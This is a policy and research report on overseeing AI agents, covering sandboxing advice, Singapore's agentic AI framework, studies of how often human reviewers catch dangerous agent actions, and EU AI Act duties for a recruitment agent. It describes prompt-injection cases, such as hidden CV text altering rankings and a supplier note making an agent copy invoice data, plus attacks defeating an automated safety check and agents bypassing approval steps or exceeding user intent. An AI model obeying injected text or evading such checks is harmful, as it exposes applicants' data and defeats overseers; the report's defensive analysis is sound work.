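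The NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox, and it is more specific than the May guidance about how to build one. It describes four levels of network access, from unrestricted connections to none, with the AI model hosted locally at the strictest level. A recruitment agent that sends email could not work at that level, but the employer could block all connections by default and allow only those to the applicant database, the mail system and the AI model. A similar scale for computing hardware runs from no isolation to a dedicated machine.

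Credentials need the same care, because a hijacked agent could do damage in any service it can log in to. The NCSC suggests placing a proxy program between the agent and the service it uses. The proxy adds the password or key to each request, so the agent never sees it and an attacker cannot trick the agent into revealing it. A hijacked agent could still send harmful requests through the proxy, so the operator also has to limit which requests the proxy passes on.

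The NCSC also asks operators to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This would help a business such as the gym's booking company find out whose agent had changed its records. Operators should also be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends controls that can quickly cut the agent's network access and connection to the model.

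## Singapore's framework and the evidence on human approval

The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions. Singapore's government gives similar advice in its framework but also warns that reviewers stop paying attention. Several 2026 studies support the warning. In the largest, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

### A voluntary framework in four parts

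Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, developed the framework. The digital ministry's 22 January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to help enterprises deploy agents responsibly. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June.

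Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies whether an organisation builds its own agent or buys one.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions:

1. Assess the risks and limit them before deployment.
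2. Make people meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls, testing and monitoring.
4. Give end users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

### Limiting tools and autonomy before deployment

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. Connecting the recruitment agent to the payroll system would widen its action-space, while letting it send invitations without waiting for a recruiter would increase its autonomy.

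Organisations should start by judging how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. Access to sensitive data and the ability to take irreversible actions increase the potential harm. Complex tasks, more autonomy and contact with outside content make harm more likely. The recruitment agent has most of these risk factors, since it holds personal data, reads text from strangers and sends emails it cannot recall. IMDA adds that some tasks suit a fixed program better than an agent.

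Once an organisation decides to go ahead with an agent, the framework recommends giving the agent only the tools its task needs, setting a procedure for it to follow and having a way to take it offline. Where possible, limits should be set in ordinary code rather than in prompt instructions. Where an organisation has to rely on a weaker limit, it should add monitoring or human review.

People should also not be able to give an agent more access than they have. For example, a recruiter who can see only one department's applicants could not give an agent access to the whole database. This rule is less strict than the one David C relays, which would give an agent reading a CV only the applicant's rights. Under the looser rule, a hijacked agent could still leak everything the recruiter can see.

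In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, divided its internal IT requests among three levels. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
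| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

Dayos keeps the agent out of its riskiest requests instead of relying on approval. The lowest level is more debatable. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but an attacker who obtained one could copy data before anyone changed the password back.

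### Dividing responsibility

IMDA suggests that an organisation's senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Under its proposal, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems.

The companies involved outside the deploying organisation may include the model's developer, the firm that sells the agent and the suppliers of its tools. The organisation should use its contracts to settle who handles security, performance and data protection, and should ask for technical features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of every tool call. If the recruitment software firm cannot supply such logs, IMDA would advise looking for another product or keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

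### Where a person has to approve

The framework recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", and describes four kinds:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a field like healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.
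- **Actions the user has chosen**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Under this list, a recruiter would approve every email from the recruitment agent. The framework advises keeping approval requests short and clear, and suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could be required to justify their decisions in writing. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action. In a separate case study on OpenClaw, the agent program from the gym incident, IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for it.

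X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. Its software shows recruiters a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and the company trains them to recognise common errors, such as an agent misreading an unconventional career. These explanations are less useful against hijacking. If hidden text in a CV raised the candidate's score, the agent could produce a plausible reason for it, and a recruiter who read only the explanation would approve the false ranking. IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

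IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It names automation bias and alert fatigue as causes of poor review. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop considering them.

### How often people approve, and how experience changes it

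The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval.

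Most of the commands were probably safe, so even a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show how many requests people approved without reading. Other figures are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. About 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

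People also give agents more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users would notice an attack. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

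Interviews suggest why attention falls. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped thinking about it once it was doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. One participant thought following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having it.

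### How well reviewers notice harm

To test reviewers directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

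The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The published counts also show that a human reviewer would have added little to the automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where the destruction of a database would not have harmed them. People may be more careful with their own systems, although many seem not to be, judging by the usage data.

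An academic study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), found similarly low awareness with a different method. In it, 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had already compromised. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs while a hidden prompt manipulated the agent's ranking. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

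Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases when they saw only a one-time disclaimer at the start. The rate was 20% with a constant on-screen reminder, and 25% when an alert interrupted the work at a suspicious output and required a response. Only 2.7% correctly identified an attack. Technical expertise did not help. Domain professionals who saw the disclaimer noticed something in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for other users, a difference that could be due to chance.

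Li and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they approved, so their result is a poor guide to how people respond to an openly destructive command. It is more relevant to the recruiter, because hidden text in a CV leaves little to notice and the shortlist would look normal.

In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily found the faulty work when an automated check failed, but when the checks passed despite an error, they often missed it and remained confident. A successful hijack usually resembles the second case, since the agent finishes its task and reports no problem.

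### What the approval request shows

A reviewer may also miss a harmful action because the request leaves out the information that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

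The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
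| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the fourth screen's effect compared with the full log ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Even on the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

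These volunteers still did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half the requests they reviewed were harmful. Seeing a bad request every minute gave them reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one among many routine prompts, which is closer to what real reviewers face.

Users can approve an agent's plan in advance instead of approving each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four oversight strategies, using 48 participants working on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to correct such actions once they appeared did not improve equally. A plan also cannot show instructions that the agent has yet to read. Approving a plan would give more protection in a design such as CaMeL, where text the agent reads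 later cannot add steps.

### How much time approval takes

If an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes a day. Thirty seconds is realistic because it falls within the range of median times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

| What the person reviews | Reviews a day | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
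| Every tool call | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Only irreversible calls, if they make up 5% | 20 | 10 minutes |

If the person instead spent the full three hours and 20 minutes on the 20 irreversible calls, each could get ten minutes, which is long enough to open an attachment or compare a candidate's ranking with the CV. Reviewing fewer calls also helps because Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts, and someone reviewing all 400 calls would pass that point within the first half-hour.

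The real share of irreversible actions may be well below 5%. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. However, a model made that estimate, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes. An agent that writes to job applicants all day would have a much higher share.

A reviewer who sees only irreversible calls can miss the steps that led to them. In the invoice example, copying the data into a file was reversible, so the reviewer would have seen only the final email. Selective review therefore needs a screen that shows where the attachment came from. It also depends on correctly identifying which actions can't be undone. For example, reading the applicant database changes nothing, but the agent may put what it read into a later message.

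### Automated checks or a human decision

These results support using fewer approvals and more automated limits. In Anthropic's study, an automated check performed equally well however long the session lasted. It also interrupts people less. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%, or one or two in a day of 400 calls. Hossain and colleagues tested an automated monitor that tracked where data came from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of attacks that ended in a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

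Automated checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's own test, its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Attackers can also target the check. Heaton reports a targeted attack on Claude Code that worked 60–80% of the time, after a commissioned test had found none that worked. This is a reason not to rely on the check alone.

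A person can know things that neither the agent nor an automated check does, such as that a supplier has gone out of business or that a manager has already filled the post. People can also improve the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three earlier systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. Human approval also makes somebody answerable for the decision, which matters to a rejected applicant. EU law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Anthropic argues for automated checks but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

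The two positions are easier to reconcile if human approval is not used as a substitute for limiting the agent's permissions. Once narrower permissions prevent the database leak, the recruiter no longer has to spot one bad message among hundreds and can spend that time checking the shortlist.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight as well as the agent. It advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick answers may mean they are approving actions automatically. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and checking that reviewers have the expertise to judge the agent's work.

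Rejection rates are hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be careless or may have a well-behaved agent. An employer could tell which by planting clearly wrong requests, as Anthropic did in its study, and making sure that approving them has no effect. For example, the employer could send a recruiter a request to approve an email with another applicant's CV attached. The employer would need a fair number of these tests because, by the rule of thumb used earlier for attack rates, a recruiter who caught all 20 planted requests could still miss up to about 15% of similar ones.

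## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act legally requires human supervision, risk management, logging and security for high-risk systems, whereas Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies can only recommend that people supervise AI agents. Companies have until at least December 2027 to comply with the Act's requirements. The relevant articles never mention prompt injection or an agent's tools, so companies have to work out what the general wording requires of a system that acts on its own.

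### How the Act covers agents

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The recruitment agent fits this definition because it infers a ranking from CVs and sends email. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for AI systems apply to agents, which are not a separate legal category, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

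The developer of the agent's underlying model has its own duties, but Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) points out that meeting them does not make the finished agent compliant. The firm that sells the agent remains responsible for it as the provider.

The Act did not use the phrase "agentic AI" until July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended it. The Omnibus added a list of codes that show which kinds of system an outside assessment body is qualified to assess. One code, for emerging technologies, includes agentic AI but does not define it. The code will not affect the firm that sells the recruitment agent. Among the Act's listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment, so the firm assesses its own compliance.

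### When an agent is high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include recruitment (point 4(a)), credit scoring and some decisions in education. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A powerful model or a high degree of autonomy does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

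The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how this works in practice. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July and does not appear to have published a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table shows how the draft treats systems used around recruitment.

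| What the system does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | It influences who advances, even if a recruiter can overrule it |
| Searches job boards and social media for suitable candidates | High-risk | It filters the people a recruiter will consider |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on the selection |
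| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy | Outside the recruitment category | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and a few similar functions. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants by their CVs almost certainly profiles them.

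Adding a human approver does not remove an agent from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons in the draft that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires oversight of high-risk systems. At most, human involvement can help show that the system's own task is minor.

The draft treats linked components, including agents that work together, as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. In the design described earlier, which separates the component that reads CVs from the one that handles the database and email, the provider therefore still has to meet the high-risk requirements for both parts.

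### How a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent sold for general office work can be high-risk from the start even if the seller never mentions recruitment. If the seller presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses such as recruitment, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications.

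If the seller has clearly excluded high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to the customer. Article 25(1)(c) makes a company the provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Jones gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Besides its own duties, that company would take on the provider's, which include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

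An employer that adapts an agent for recruitment could have trouble meeting these requirements, because it did not build the agent. The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) to require the original provider to supply documents, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. That duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which a cautious provider will do. Article 25(4) separately requires written agreements with the suppliers of models, tools and components, but exempts publicly available open-source products other than general-purpose models. If the agent program is open-source, the employer might therefore get help from the model's developer but not from the program's developers.

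The Act does not specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, so it is unclear whether one would occur if a recruiter asked the office agent to rank 50 CVs one afternoon without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, an employer would be wise to block the agent's access to applicants' files or prohibit such requests.

### The dates now in force

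The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline for systems such as the recruitment agent. Much of the commentary from earlier in 2026 still gives that deadline.

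| System | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act already apply to agents, including the bans on certain manipulative practices and, since 2 August 2026, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

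Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception covers the type and model of system, so a firm that sold one copy of its recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

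This gives sellers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, which would harm security if it discouraged them from improving their defences. But few agents are likely to benefit for long, because sellers often replace the underlying model and add tools.

### Risk management and testing under Article 9

The Omnibus did not change Articles 9, 12, 14 or 15, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them and keep reviewing both throughout the system's life.

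Article 9(2) covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The recruitment agent is intended to read strangers' CVs, so its provider has to consider hidden text in them, whether or not an applicant who puts it there is misusing the system. After the hireEZ study, a provider would struggle to argue that this risk is unforeseeable.

Article 9(5) requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual that CVs may contain hidden text would therefore not be enough if a design change could remove the danger. For example, the agent could convert each CV to an image and read only the text that a person would see. An applicant could still write an instruction in plain view, but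 a recruiter might notice it.

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Attack success rates fit this wording well. For example, a provider might decide before testing that an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario must never get records out of the company and may change a ranking in no more than 2% of scenarios. The Act leaves the thresholds and the attacker's strength to the provider, as the NIST framework does, but a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) can challenge the provider's choices.

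### What the logs must show

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 12(2), the records must help to identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 12(3) sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment agent, for example, must decide which events are relevant.

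A log of only the agent's actions would be of limited use after a hijacking, because those actions can look routine. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the text the model read before it requested the query, the inputs to each tool and the identity of the account that ran it. Jones recommends recording what the agent requested, what actually happened, and which versions of the model and the company's policy were active.

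### Human oversight under Article 14

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, so an agent that sends invitations without review needs stronger oversight than one that only drafts them. Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do.

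| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | The recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Follow its tool calls and know that hidden text can distort a ranking |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a tidy shortlist can be wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a matching score measures and leaves out |
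| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Restore a rejected candidate to the shortlist |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent and hold any unsent emails |

Article 14(4)(b) requires only that people can remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system. In the studies of human approval, people who were shown reminders and disclaimers still missed most manipulated results. To make oversight effective, as Article 14(1) requires, providers will have to do more than display a warning.

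The power to reverse an output is harder to provide for an agent than for a system that only gives advice, because a recruiter can ignore a bad score but cannot recall a rejection letter that the agent has already sent. Article 14(4)(d) does not quite require human approval before every irreversible action, since the abilities it lists apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and overriding is an alternative to reversing. For messages that decide whether someone is considered for a job, however, prior approval is the only dependable way to give the overseer any of these powers.

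Article 14(2) describes human oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot give its agent more access to the applicant database than it needs and rely on a recruiter to catch the resulting leak.

### Oversight by design or for each action

Providers and deployers disagree about how to prove that oversight works. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the Commission's Futurium forum, argues that approving an agent once, before deployment, cannot satisfy Article 14. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call would pass a safety check on its own, but the three in sequence could amount to stealing data and then destroying the evidence.

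The post therefore proposes software that would permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the decision. Each risk score would come with a measure of uncertainty. For instance, an action with a score of 0.4 and a likely range of 0.35 to 0.45 might go through, while one with the same score and a range of 0.15 to 0.85 would go to a reviewer. The records would form a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The post promotes an open-source tool that keeps such records, so its author has an interest in the conclusion.

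Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question was why anyone had given the agent those three permissions together. He argued that checking actions as they happen should not excuse careless design, and that a checking tool nobody can inspect only moves the problem. He compared constant checking to regulating banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and refer only a few to people. He wrote that without records of what the agent did, the company's account of its design was "governance-by-affidavit". The two eventually agreed that an agent needs both careful design and checks on its actions as they happen.

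The Act supports parts of each position. Article 14(1) is a design requirement, but its purpose is to let people oversee the system during use. Article 14 does not require a separate human decision on each action of an ordinary high-risk system. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that the legislators did not intend such a rule elsewhere. Article 12 provides a stronger legal basis for recording individual actions, because an agent's dangerous situations arise from particular tool calls.

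The recruitment agent's provider could document why the agent needs both the database and the mailbox, and log each use of them. If the agent then mailed out the applicant database, the log would be proof of it, but preventing it would have required a restriction or an approval step.

### Whether Article 15 covers prompt injection

Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Article 15(5), the main security provision, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Goal hijacking closely fits this description. The job applicant is a third party who is allowed to submit a CV but not to set the ranking, and the hidden text exploits the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

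Article 15(5) lists several kinds of attack that technical measures must address where appropriate. The list does not include prompt injection, which is unsurprising because the Commission first proposed the Act in 2021. The closest match is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act describes as adversarial examples or model evasion. Those terms come from research on classifiers, where one example is an image altered so that a model misidentifies a road sign. A provider could argue that a model that follows an injected instruction has not misclassified anything and is doing what developers trained it to do.

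The objection is weak, because the model does make a mistake about who is speaking, and Edelman and colleagues could detect it in the model's internal activations. The list of attacks in Article 15(5) also includes confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", and the word "include" shows that the list is not complete. Even if prompt injection were not one of the named attacks, the general duty at the start of the paragraph would cover it. Measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, so a provider needs a plan for injections that succeed.

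An applicant who adds invisible keywords but no instructions to a CV is trying to alter the output, but it is debatable whether a ranking system that counts keywords has a vulnerability or is simply inaccurate. Article 15(1) applies either way, since the ranking has to be appropriately accurate. A malicious employee with permission to use the agent may not be an "unauthorised third party", so the provider would have to address that risk under Article 9.

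Tool misuse without an attacker falls mainly under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. An agent that deletes valid records because it misunderstood a request would come under this paragraph. Nannini and colleagues cite Article 15(4) for the cybersecurity duty, but that duty is in Article 15(5) in both the Official Journal and the European Commission's *Article 15*. The distinction matters because a company that planned only for attacks would miss the agent's own errors.

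### Why the limits belong outside the model

The Act does not mention least privilege or say where a provider should enforce limits on an agent, so the case for enforcing them outside the model is an inference from the text. Nannini and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity duty logically requires any standard applying it to systems with tools to deal with privileges in the system's architecture.

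Article 9(5) supports limiting an agent's access to data. It requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, and it is plainly feasible to give a recruitment agent a database account that covers only one vacancy. Telling the agent in its system prompt not to reveal other applicants' records is a weaker measure against the same risk, and a provider that relied on the prompt alone would have to explain why it had not used the stronger one.

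Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". If an agent can send out thousands of people's records, its model's having resisted every attack in testing is a poor argument for compliance, because new attacks have often defeated models that did well in earlier tests. The same argument may be fair for an agent that can do nothing worse than misfile a document.

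The provider does not control every limit on the agent, since the employer chooses which account and mailbox to connect. The Act partly addresses this through the instructions for use. Article 13(3) requires them to state the level of cybersecurity the provider tested and the circumstances that could reduce it, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow them. If the instructions limit the agent's access to the vacancy it is handling, an employer that connects the whole applicant database is in breach. Without any instructions on access, an authority has much less to enforce under Article 26(1).

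### What Article 26 requires of the employer

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, but the employer has several of its own under Article 26:

- **Oversight (26(2)):** assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- **Input data (26(4)):** make sure that data under the employer's control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
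- **Monitoring (26(5)):** watch the system as the instructions describe, suspend it and tell the provider and the authority if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.
- **Logs (26(6)):** keep those under the employer's control for at least six months.
- **Notice (26(11)):** tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

The person who oversees an agent needs authority as much as training. A junior recruiter who notices strange rankings must be able to stop the agent during a busy hiring round without first persuading a manager. The word "support" suggests that the employer must also give the overseer enough time. An employer that expects one person to approve hundreds of emails an hour would struggle to show that it had provided that support.

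The duty on input data is awkward to apply to recruitment because the employer chooses which CVs to give the agent but does not control what applicants write in them. The employer can at least check incoming files for hidden text, and should probably do so if the provider's instructions mention the risk.

It is also unclear when a hijacking counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a leak of applicants' records or a discriminatory ranking. A single undeserved interview probably would not qualify. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because an unfair ranking might not come to light until a rejected applicant complains.

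Authorities can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A provider assesses its system before selling it, but agents change afterwards. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). If someone other than the provider makes the change, they become the new provider under Article 25(1)(b), as long as the system remains high-risk.

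The same concept determines how long an older system stays outside the Act, because a recital treats the "significant changes" in Article 111(2) as equivalent in substance to it. The table applies the definition to the recruitment agent. These are probable readings, since no authority has yet ruled on such cases.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The employer narrows the agent's access to the database | Not substantial, because security improves |
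| The seller installs a new model that passes tests it planned in the first assessment | Not substantial |
| The seller installs a model it had not planned for, and injections succeed more often | Substantial, because compliance with Article 15 suffers |
| The employer connects the payroll system against the instructions | Substantial if it weakens security, and the employer becomes the provider |
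| The employer uses the agent to choose staff for promotion | Substantial, because the purpose is new, and the employer becomes the provider |

A provider can reduce the number of new assessments by planning ahead. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Article 13(3)(c) also requires the provider to describe such changes to deployers. A statement that the agent "will adapt to its users" would be too vague to serve as a plan because it would cover almost anything the agent might do.

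### Whether agents that drift can comply

An agent's behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it. The agent may save notes about earlier tasks and behave differently because of them, or the company that runs the underlying model may update that model. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable" drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

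Article 12(2)(a) of the AI Act requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. If a provider cannot trace how its agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. It would also have trouble showing that the agent performs consistently throughout its life, as Article 15(1) requires. For example, a recruitment agent might note which candidates recruiters accept and gradually start to favour one university. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to address such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. To do so, the provider would need to notice the shift.

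Stated this way, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because a system with untraceable changes cannot meet a duty to make changes traceable. Its practical importance depends on how many agents drift in this way, and there are several reasons to think that providers can avoid most such drift.

Many agents do not change their model as they work. An agent may answer the same prompt differently because of random variation, which a provider can measure before sale. If the provider fixes the model version and the tool list and clears the agent's memory after each vacancy, most remaining changes will come from updates that somebody chose to install. Memory is usually stored as text, so the agent's software can log each note as the agent writes it and delete the note later. If another company runs the model, the provider can use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to require notice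 of updates.

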